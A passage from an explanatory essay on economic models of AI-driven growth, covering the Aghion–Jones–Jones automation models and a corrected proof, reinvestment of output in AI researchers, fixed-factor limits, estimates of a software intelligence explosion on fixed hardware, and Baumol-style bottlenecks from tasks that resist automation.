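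The Cobb–Douglas formula is a weaker part of the argument. It implies that the automated share of tasks equals capital's share of income, so automating 76% of tasks would more than double capital's share from its present third. Aghion and colleagues object that Zeira's model predicts that capital's share and growth both rise with automation, when both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. They consider an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 the natural case, and in that case a singularity requires machines to do every task. Partial automation is therefore enough only if tasks substitute for each other more easily than they believe.

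### The mistake in the published proof

The derivation of γ assumes that capital stays proportional to output. This is true when growth is steady, but in an explosion output grows faster than the capital stock, because machines take time to accumulate. The singularity therefore needs a separate proof, and the last step of the proof in the published chapter by Aghion and colleagues is wrong. Jones marks the mistake in his annotated copy and credits Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof in *Growth given Cobb-Douglas Automation*.

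The published proof uses the same method as the research-only example. Aghion and colleagues multiply the two growth rates together and consider the case in which ideas grow faster than capital, so that the square of g_A is larger than the product. But K no longer cancels. They remove it by replacing the product with smaller and smaller expressions until only powers of A are left:

g_A² > A^(b−1) × A^(φ−1) × A^η × A^(a−1)

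The proof is valid up to this line. The last step collects the powers and gives the right-hand side as A^(γ−1), but the exponents add up to η + a + b + φ − 3. With η = 1 and a = b = φ = 1/2, the sum is −1/2, while γ − 1 is 1. The proof therefore shows only that growth stays above a bound that falls as ideas accumulate, so growth could still fade. With η = 1 and φ = −2.1, the sum is negative for every possible pair of automated shares.

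Rearranging that line could not have saved the proof, because replacing K with A removes the information about how capital responds to ideas. The loop's strength comes from that response, which has exponent η/(1 − a).

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, confirms the error and gives a shorter proof than Trammell's. He had long suspected that a cleaner proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof that he calls elegant.

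It starts by replacing capital and ideas with two new variables:

z = K^(1−a) and x = A^(1−φ)

These powers are chosen to cancel the diminishing returns. The equation for capital contains K^a, and when it is rewritten for z this term disappears. The term A^φ disappears from the equation for ideas in the same way. Leaving out wear and writing c₁ and c₂ for constants, the system becomes

dz/dt = c₁ x^n, with n = η/(1 − φ)

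dx/dt = c₂ z^m, with m = b/(1 − a)

Each variable now depends only on the other, and the product mn is exactly γ. The next step is to find how z and x move together. The proof that Jones prints does this by differentiating a second time, but dividing the first equation by the second is quicker and gives the same result:

z^m dz = (c₁/c₂) x^n dx

Integrating both sides shows that z^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to x^(n+1). Substituting this into the equation for x leaves a single variable:

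dx/dt ∝ x^p, with p = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

The variable x reaches infinity at a finite date when p > 1. This means that mn + m > m + 1, so γ = mn > 1. In the example with η = 1 and a = b = φ = 1/2, m is 1, n is 2 and p is 1.5.

Depreciation doesn't change the threshold. It subtracts a fixed percentage from capital's growth rate each year, which can delay an explosion but can't prevent one if the growth rate would otherwise rise without limit. The condition on γ therefore still holds. Trammell says the chapter's central conclusions also hold, but warns that its mistakes make it harder to trust results that a reader hasn't checked.

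### A technology that improves itself

In the examples so far, growth explodes because machines take over tasks. Many futurists expect a different order of events, in which an AI first makes itself vastly more intelligent and then transforms the economy. To model this, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity. The AI works on its own cognitive productivity, which follows

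dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+ω)

This equation has the same form as the one-variable loop, with ω in place of ε, so A_cog becomes infinite at a finite date if ω is positive. Capital does not appear in the equation.

Whether output becomes infinite too depends on the physical tasks. If they are not essential, unlimited cognitive productivity is enough to make output infinite. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that they are essential, in which case even an infinitely intelligent AI might raise output only modestly by doing cognitive tasks better. But it could also find ways to improve physical tasks, which they write as

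dA_phys/dt = A_cog^χ F(K, L)

where F(K, L) stands for the contribution of capital and labour, and χ measures how much intelligence speeds up physical innovation. (They call this exponent γ, although it has nothing to do with the loop strength.) They conclude that A_phys explodes as well whenever χ is positive.

That conclusion needs a stronger condition. Suppose that capital and labour stay fixed, ω is 1 and A_cog becomes infinite in year 10. If χ is 1/2, the speed of physical innovation also goes to infinity in year 10, but it is extremely high only for a very short time. Total progress over the ten years equals 20 years of progress at the original speed. With fixed capital and labour, A_phys becomes infinite only if χ is at least as large as ω. An explosion in intelligence can therefore leave physical technology at a finite level, even if no physical law limits it. Aghion and colleagues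 mention that such a law might also exist, and they would represent it as a ceiling on A_phys.

### The authors' own objections

Aghion and colleagues raise four objections to these results. Some essential tasks may never be automated, which would rule out the explosions that require full automation. Even fully automated research may slow down if good ideas become scarce, because AI could get better at finding ideas without increasing the number left to find. An essential task may improve very slowly even after machines take it over, just as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. Finally, if new inventions replace old ones almost immediately, people may no longer earn enough from innovation to do the work that machines can't.

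## Reinvesting output in AI researchers

In the Aghion–Jones–Jones examples, people are the one input that investment can't increase, and the loop strength γ depends on how much of the work they still do. Suppose AI systems can do everything workers and researchers do. Ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI workers and researchers, and the new researchers find more ideas. Growth can then explode even if ideas quickly get harder to find, as long as the economy doesn't depend too heavily on something else in fixed supply, such as land or good sites for producing energy.

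### What a bigger research budget buys

Rich countries already spend some of their extra output on research. But wages rise with output per worker, so when both output and the research budget double, the budget pays the same number of scientists twice as much. To employ more scientists, the country has to take people away from other jobs, and it can't do that forever. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that labour is unique among the key drivers of growth because an economy can't reinvest output to get more of it, the way it can with machines or energy production.

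Running an AI researcher takes a certain amount of hardware and electricity, so twice the output can pay for twice as many. Trammell and Korinek assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, while the fastest doubling of the human population took almost forty years.

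The loop can start even if AI workers are expensive. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can build either ordinary equipment or robots that do any job. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and eventually a robot becomes the better investment. If capital's share of income is one third, this happens once a robot that replaces one worker costs less than twice the value of the equipment each worker uses. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and employment at 180 million, or about $390,000 of capital per worker. A robot would then be worth building for up to about $780,000 if it lasts as long as other capital. Chips become obsolete within a few years, which lowers this figure considerably.

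### When extra output meant extra people

For most of history, more output led to more researchers because it supported a larger population. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Tom Davidson's 2021 comparison of this older feedback loop with the AI version.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) formalises the old loop by assuming, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows until output per person is back at subsistence. Farming needs land, and the amount of land is fixed, so output is

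Y = A L^(1−ν)

where ν is land's share of income. If output per person always returns to the same level, L must be proportional to A^(1/ν). With ν equal to one half, doubling A lets the land support four times as many people. Using L as the research input in the idea production function then gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ/ν − (1−φ))

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, that is, if the returns to research, r, exceed ν. In Kremer's simplest version, where λ and φ are both 1, the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which roughly matches his data.

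He also compared regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If his model is right, the more populous regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was technologically ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This ranking fits the model, but there are only five regions, and they differed in much more than population.

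Around 1900 the link between output and population broke in industrial countries, where families had fewer children as they became richer, a change known as the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, so the population curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 soon stopped fitting the data.

Biology would have limited the old loop anyway, because a human population can't grow by much more than 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this explains why no economy has sustained extremely fast growth. For returns to research of 1 and a capital share of 30%, they calculate that output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population. The correct figure is 2.4 times, which their own formula gives for capital, because output and capital must grow at the same rate on a balanced path. That would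 still limit growth to about 7% a year.

The historical evidence for the old loop is weaker than the theory. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about how well such models fit the distant past and how reliable the data are, citing reviews by Ben Garfinkel and David Roodman. World population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are reconstructions, and there are so few data points that it is hard to distinguish a smooth acceleration from two jumps, one at the start of farming and one at the Industrial Revolution. Some economists also consider institutions more fundamental than population. If they are right, simply adding researchers may do less than Kremer's model implies.

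If population growth did make economic growth accelerate, the returns to research must have exceeded land's share of income in farming economies. That share was almost certainly well above natural resources' share of income today, so the same returns would be more than enough to sustain the feedback loop of reinvesting output in AI researchers.

### How large the fixed factor can be

Let X stand for everything that investment can increase, including chips, robots and factories, and let W be a fixed factor with a share ν of income:

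Y = A^η X^(1−ν) W^ν

If X stays proportional to output, it is also proportional to A^(η/ν). Research input rises in proportion to X, so g_A is proportional to A^(λη/ν − (1−φ)). Growth explodes if

r η > ν

This is the condition γ > 1 again, with land in place of the human workers. For η = 1, Erdil and Besiroglu write it as r + d > 1, where d = 1 − ν is the returns to scale on all inputs that investment can increase. At λ = η = 1 and φ = −2.1, the condition holds only if the fixed factor's share, ν, is below about 0.32.

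Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share isn't rising appreciably. The table shows how much room that leaves. Its last column assumes a constant saving rate, no depreciation, φ = −2.1 and an economy already on the path to the singularity.

| Fixed factor's share, ν | γ at φ = −2.1 | φ must be above | Years left when output grows by 10% a year |
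|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no lower limit | 51 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | −19 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | −9 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | −4 | 118 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | −2.3 | about 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −1 | no singularity |

If the fixed factor has a share of 5%, growth would still explode even if the returns to research were a sixth of the estimate. The singularity also arrives at nearly the same date as it would with no fixed factor. The delay becomes long only near the threshold.

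The explosion depends on research responding to output. Trammell and Korinek also consider a version in which ideas improve at a constant rate set outside the model. A fixed factor with a 5% share then keeps growth finite, at 20 times the growth rate of ideas. If ideas improve by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital has its present share of one third. They call the difference between this and a true explosion a technicality, which is probably right for the first few decades.

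The figure of 0.32 applies if research doesn't need the fixed factor. If land or energy sites matter as much for research as for goods, research input rises less than proportionally with X, and the fixed factor's share must be below 0.24. Machines and other inputs that investment can increase must then have a combined share above 76% in both sectors, the same threshold as in the Aghion–Jones–Jones model with partial automation.

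A more serious concern is that land's share may not stay at 5%. The formula for Y keeps the share constant because its elasticity of substitution between machines and land is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, land's share rises as machines accumulate, eventually approaching 100%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share would pass 0.32 once there were nine times as many machines per unit of land. At 0.8, it would take a roughly 6,700-fold increase. Today's low share is therefore good evidence that growth would accelerate at first, but it can't show for how long.

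### Why growth explodes at any φ when nothing is fixed

With no fixed factor, the condition holds for every φ below 1, as Trammell found for full automation of both sectors. This may seem implausible, since it includes values such as φ = −10, at which ideas get harder to find very quickly.

Machines can multiply without new ideas. A factory run by AI workers can build a second factory, and the two can build two more, so the number of AI researchers can grow exponentially even with existing technology. If research input grows exponentially, so does the stock of ideas. A very negative φ only makes the stock grow more slowly. At φ = −10, it grows by 1% each time research input grows by about 11%. Each new idea also lets machines build other machines faster, which raises the growth rate of research input itself.

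The economy in the previous section saved 25% of its output, and its machines produced goods worth 30% of their cost each year. Suppose that nothing wears out, λ is 1 and the economy is already on its accelerating path. Lower values of φ, which make research harder, then delay the singularity but don't prevent it. It is 20 years away if φ is 0.5, 55 years if φ is −2.1, and 160 years if φ is −10.

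Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation of an explosion depends on the number of machines being able to grow faster than the stock of ideas. Doubling both quadruples output, but even returns that large don't guarantee an explosion. If the two always had to grow in proportion, r would have to exceed one half, and the economy-wide estimate is 0.32. An explosion is possible at lower values of r because the economy can make up for scarce ideas with many more machines. The result weakens if many of those machines would be useless without better designs.

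### Erdil and Besiroglu's assessment

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by at least 30%. Their main argument that AI could cause it relies on the loop through ideas. Their second argument is that if AI workers are cheap enough, an economy could grow by 30% a year without new ideas, just by building more of these workers and the equipment they use.

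They estimate that the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000, in which case a saving rate of 20% is enough for 30% growth. But the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If it is ten times higher than estimated, the same saving rate gives growth of only 6%. The calculation also leaves out robots. An industrial welding robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. On the other hand, the price of computing power was halving about every two and a half years, and software may eventually use it more efficiently than the brain does.

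One objection to this second argument is that a larger AI workforce may be unable to raise people's living standards as fast as it raises the number of workers. Doubling the human population might double world output without making anyone richer, but the extra output from AI workers has to go to the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that output would rise enormously if everyone lived as the richest people in their country do, which requires no new technology.

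Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, which they consider the least robust, is that automation could cause a one-off rise in output as it spreads. If machines take over 90% of tasks and do them in almost unlimited quantities, output might rise a hundredfold even though people remain a bottleneck in the other 10%. Over ten years, that would be growth of 58% a year, but the growth would then stop.

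Four of the nine objections they review directly concern the reinvestment loop. They take the possibility of another fixed factor most seriously. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. They estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold, based on this record alone. They are more optimistic when they look at particular resources. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and humanity uses around a thousandth of the energy that arrives as sunlight, though Trammell and Korinek put that share at less than a five-thousandth. If land use grew in proportion to output, output could rise 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% growth a year.

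The time needed to build factories may also prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in single years, so explosive growth would need only twice China's best rate. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because China could copy technology and buy equipment that already existed elsewhere. They judge it unlikely (10–33% probability) that any fixed or slowly growing factor would block explosive growth.

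They consider each of the other three objections very unlikely (1–10%) to block it. Research could prove even harder than present estimates imply, but the argument from cheap AI workers would still hold. Physical limits, such as the efficiency of computation, are too far away to matter this century. Computers, electricity and cars did not accelerate growth, but none of them turned labour into something that investment could increase. This last reply seems right, but it also means that growth since 1900 is not a direct test of the loop.

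Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives, and they call probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. This judgement relies on the objections being correlated. They give five of the nine objections a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth, and the other four a 1–10% chance. If the objections were independent, taking the middle of each range would leave only a 24% chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are correlated because sufficiently capable AI would find ways around many bottlenecks at once. This is plausible, but much of the difference between 24% and even odds depends on it.

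### Several technologies that improve each other

Returns to research differ widely between technologies, which a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent. They are about 0.32 for the whole economy, but Trammell and Korinek derive a value of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that chip research received no help from other industries. The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues therefore gives each technology its own research sector. Progress or automation in one sector can make research in others more productive, which they call the technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector, which they call the economic feedback loop.

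With many sectors, a single product of parameters no longer captures the whole loop. The model uses a matrix of elasticities instead, in which each entry gives the percentage effect of 1% more of one thing on the yearly additions to another. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. The Aghion–Jones–Jones model, with one stock of ideas and one of capital, is a two-by-two example:

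| | Effect of 1% more ideas | Effect of 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas added each year | φ% | b% |
| Capital added each year | η% | a% |

Suppose ideas and capital both increase, though not necessarily by the same percentage. For one ratio of these percentage increases, the yearly additions to each stock rise by the same multiple of that stock's own increase. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, μ. If μ is 1.2, a stock that is 10% larger receives additions that are about 12% larger, so the additions outgrow the stock and the growth rate rises. If μ is below 1, the additions grow more slowly than the stocks, and growth slows. The threshold is 1 for the same reason that steady growth in a single variable requires an exponent of exactly 1.

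The eigenvalue is the larger solution of

(μ − φ)(μ − a) = η b

At μ = 1, the left-hand side is (1 − φ)(1 − a). If ηb is larger than this, μ must be above 1 for the two sides to be equal. That inequality is equivalent to ηb/[(1 − a)(1 − φ)] > 1, which is the condition on γ, so μ is above 1 exactly when γ is. For example, at η = 1 and a = b = φ = 1/2, μ is 1.21 and γ is 2. With φ = −2.1 instead, μ is 0.68 and γ is 0.32.

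AI research has several such loops, and because they all increase the same workforce, their strengths add up. The effective number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency, chip efficiency and the number of chips. Suppose a 1% increase in AI researchers eventually improves software by x% and chips by y%, and raises output enough to buy z% more chips. The workforce then grows by a further (x + y + z)%, and growth explodes if this sum exceeds 1.

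When software research alone is slightly too weak to sustain the acceleration, a small amount of automation elsewhere can push the sum over the threshold. For example, if returns to software research are 0.8 and AI does all of that research, x is 0.8, which is just short. If AI also does 5% of chip research, with returns of 5, y is 0.25 and the sum already exceeds the threshold. If it also does 5% of the tasks in goods production, while ordinary capital keeps its share of one third, z adds about 0.07.

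The numbers in this example are illustrative, but Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years in a simulation with a similar structure, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. Since most of the automation is in software, the software loop probably contributes most to the singularity, though the other sectors add to it. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if tasks are automated fast enough.

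Forethought's earlier essay *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* drew on mathematics that two of the four economists, Halperin and Houlden, were then preparing. It gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. In the chip production loop, AI helps to build more chips, so this loop comes closest to machines multiplying without new ideas. The odds are judgements supported only by qualitative arguments. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* found no research that put a time frame on the full automation of computer production.

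The economic loop could also matter if AI researchers run short of something other than computing power. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn while working. Even a large number of brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the economy to grow. If that information increases in proportion to output, research input does too, and the strength of the loop depends on how much extra output each idea makes possible.

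Nobody has yet measured the combined strength of all these loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback as future work. It also calls for measuring the returns to research away from the balanced growth path. The ratio r describes how ideas respond in the long run to steadily growing research input, but in an explosion, research input might double every year, and ideas would have much less time to catch up.

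## AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware

A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can install a better algorithm on chips it already owns. If the algorithm lets an AI system do the same work with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, each efficiency gain lets the company run more copies to look for the next one. Progress in this software-only loop could accelerate without new chips or any change in the rest of the economy.

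### Better algorithms act like extra researchers

Let C be the computing power that a company uses for research, and let A now stand for software efficiency, the number of AI researchers that one unit of computing power can run. The AI workforce is then

R = C A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^φ = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

Since C is fixed, the right-hand side is proportional to A^(λ+φ). This is the one-variable loop with ε = λ + φ − 1, which has a singularity when r > 1.

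The one-variable loop assumed that research input rises in proportion to ideas. That assumption has a basis for software, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when each one needs half the computation. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 had already made the same assumption, in models where AI researchers speed up the improvement of computer chips.

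A one-off purchase of chips can make a singularity happen sooner, but it can't cause one that wouldn't otherwise happen. Doubling C multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of A, but it doesn't change λ + φ, which determines whether there is a singularity.

The formula applies only once AI systems do all of the research. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but they don't treat this figure as a measure of R. An agent can run for a long time without discovering much, and OpenAI also reports that human steering remains important.

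### How slow an explosion can be

The growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. If 1 − φ is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6, ε is 0.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, blow-up comes after 3/(1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. If r is 0.8 instead, ε is −0.1 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so there is no blow-up.

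| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings in the first year | 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Doublings in the first two years | 6.5 | 8 | 11.1 |
| Doublings in the first three years | 9.0 | 12 | 23.5 |
| Length of the next doubling after three years | 5.6 months | 3 months | 18 days |

After one year, efficiency has risen about 23-fold at r = 1.2 and 12-fold at r = 0.8. Measurements of software progress are rough enough that an observer could easily miss this difference. After three years, efficiency has risen about 12-million-fold at r = 1.2 and 500-fold at r = 0.8.

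The explosion may never get that far. If software on fixed hardware can become only about a thousand times more efficient, the loop at r = 1.2 reaches that limit after 22 months, when it is running only twice as fast as at the start.

The speed also depends on λ. With λ = 1 and the same r of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the blow-up comes after about 27 months instead of 45. Li and colleagues take their illustrative values from Chan and colleagues, who put λ at 1.40 and 1 − φ at 1.01. Those values give an r of 1.39, and if the first doubling took three months, the blow-up would come in under 13 months. But a λ of 1.40 means AI researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1.

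### Eth and Davidson's argument

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI able to do all AI research could plausibly set off such an explosion. They expect research to speed up sharply even before the feedback starts. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so in early 2025 the chips that had trained a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect this to reach millions by the time AI can do all the research. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and that the larger workforce might cut this to a month or two.

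The jump could come after full automation. The first systems able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation they needed.

Eth and Davidson imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month and doubles its efficiency with the first two papers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the singularity comes after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time efficiency does.

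These two cases correspond to r = 0.63 and r = 1.7. Eth and Davidson measure r against cumulative research effort, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last and the blow-up comes in under three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this very roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined. So a feedback loop could be quite disruptive before it fizzles out.

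Eth and Davidson start their estimate of r from a study of image recognition by the research organisation Epoch, which put r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. This gives 4, a figure they advise treating with a lot of scepticism.

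Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures miss. Epoch's image-recognition study covers only the efficiency of training. Fine-tuning, better prompting and faster inference multiply the gains from better training. They think this might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made the past discoveries while their hardware for experiments was growing quickly, and in a software-only loop it would not grow. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

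That range spans the threshold. If the first doubling takes one month, r = 2 gives a blow-up in 3.4 months, while at r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result more than the data do, since halving the image-recognition estimate is enough to change the prediction from an explosion to slowing growth. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion reasonably likely but think nobody can be confident either way.

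An explosion also needs r to stay above 1 as software improves. On fixed hardware there is presumably a best possible AI system, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, because humans are simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect the first fully capable systems to need orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. An explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, because fewer of the easy discoveries will have been made.

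Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress roughly exponential, as it would be at r = 1, by restricting research when it seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Training each new generation

Some improvements, such as better prompts, work on an existing model. But companies usually train their most capable models from scratch, which can take months. If every generation took that long, the loop could not keep speeding up.

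Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use part of the gain to train a system with ten times as much effective computing power and the rest to cut a two-month run to 20 days. If it could repeat this forever, all its training runs together would take 90 days. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. They admit that this might fail, because efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve systems.

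Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his spreadsheet model, retraining roughly triples the length of an explosion if the first training run lasts 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the run lasts 30 days. Unless he assumes very extreme parameter values, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. His theoretical analysis gives a smaller delay because it assumes that training runs shrink gradually beforehand and are already very short when the fastest phase begins. It is a strong assumption that training runs can keep shrinking forever, and Ord shows that a true singularity is impossible if the loop has any fixed minimum length.

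### More researchers or abler ones

With R = CA, software progress increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than running extra copies. This seems right, because a thousand competent mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would. But the model is a lower bound only if the rest of it is correct, and a shortage of hardware for experiments could make progress slower than the equation predicts.

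Making automated researchers more capable may also be harder than making more of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that companies now get high-quality training data from people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate how they work. No human expert can demonstrate superhuman work, so AI systems would have to produce that data themselves. The essay predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

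The number of AI researchers a company can run on fixed hardware depends on which kind of efficiency improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But more efficient training doesn't by itself let a company run more copies, because each copy must also use less computation when it runs. Eth and Davidson assume that both kinds of efficiency double at about the same rate, though they acknowledge that Epoch's estimates for training don't directly measure how efficiently trained models run.

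A more general condition allows for these differences. Let e be the percentage by which effective research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. The loop then accelerates if

r e > 1

The equation R = CA sets e to 1. If greater efficiency also makes each researcher more able, e might be 1.5, and r would only have to exceed 0.67. If much of the improvement is of little use for research, e might be 0.6, and r would have to exceed 1.67. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* splits e into the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of capabilities on research, and its rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold for now.

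### Why output may not follow

The loop depends on AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, which may be a different skill from doing most of the work in an economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Whether the loop accelerates depends only on the narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while output grows much as before.

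How much broad capabilities grow depends on how much they gain from each doubling of software efficiency. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency also doubles broad capabilities, but each further doubling contributes 10% less than the one before, so the second produces 0.9 of a doubling, the third 0.81, and so on. These contributions add up to ten doublings, so broad capabilities would rise only about a thousandfold even if software efficiency became infinite.

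Broad capabilities might not even accelerate as software efficiency approaches its singularity. In the example with r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the last but adds only 90% as much to broad capabilities, so broad progress slows down. If the contribution shrank by only 5% each time, broad progress would speed up without limit, but the total gain would still be finite, at 20 doublings, or about a millionfold. The software singularity produces a singularity in broad capabilities only if the contributions add up to infinity, as they do when every doubling contributes the same amount.

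Contributions may shrink partly because AI systems learn best where a computer can check the answer. It's easy to measure whether a new algorithm runs faster, but much harder to judge whether a business plan or a legal strategy is good. Ord observes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them. Unlimited computing power, or software efficient enough to have the same effect, might not solve this problem.

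Some measures of capability can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. This time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, which only means that its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%. Other systems might still solve much harder problems.

Software efficiency can hit a limit when AI can improve only part of a system. Suppose a system spends half its computation on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient saves half the computation, so overall efficiency only doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

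The distinction between narrow and broad is less sharp in practice. Computers can also check much of mathematics and programming, so rapid progress in those fields could accompany an explosion in algorithms. That progress would have some economic value and might spill over into other work. But many jobs involve physical tasks, which can limit output, as in the Aghion–Jones–Jones model of self-improving AI.

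If output did not rise, software improvements alone would have to sustain a narrow explosion, without the economic feedback loop. An AI company could still expand by attracting investment or taking revenue from competitors, even if the economy hardly grew.

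## Tasks that resist automation

Even if AI improved its own software without limit, people might still have to rewire old buildings and look after patients. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to lose share of the economy to slowly improving ones, including many services. A farm worker now produces far more food than before, but people need only so much food, so farming's share of output and jobs has fallen towards zero. Growth then depends more and more on work that is essential but hard to improve, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

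### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues combine Baumol's observation with automation in a model where output requires many different tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula for output is simple:

1/Y = the average of 1/X over all tasks

where X is the amount of each task. Suppose X is 1 for every task, so Y is also 1. If machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities, 1/X falls to zero for those tasks but stays at 1 for the others. The average is one half, so output only doubles. The other half of the tasks are weak links, which limit output however well the machines perform.

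If machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest, with both spread evenly over their tasks, the formula becomes

1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L

When machines take over another task, the existing machines have to cover more tasks, but the workers can concentrate on fewer. With half the tasks automated, output can't exceed 4L, however many machines there are. With 90% automated, the limit is 100L.

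Machines can take over most tasks without most income going to capital. Automation raises capital's share of income, but as machines become plentiful, the price of their work falls, which lowers that share. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do almost everything, but capital's share is still only about a third.

### Three cases for research

Research also consists of many tasks, such as analysing data and running experiments. Suppose machines do half of them and the number of human researchers is fixed. The table shows how much faster discoveries arrive as the number of machines increases, for a given stock of ideas.

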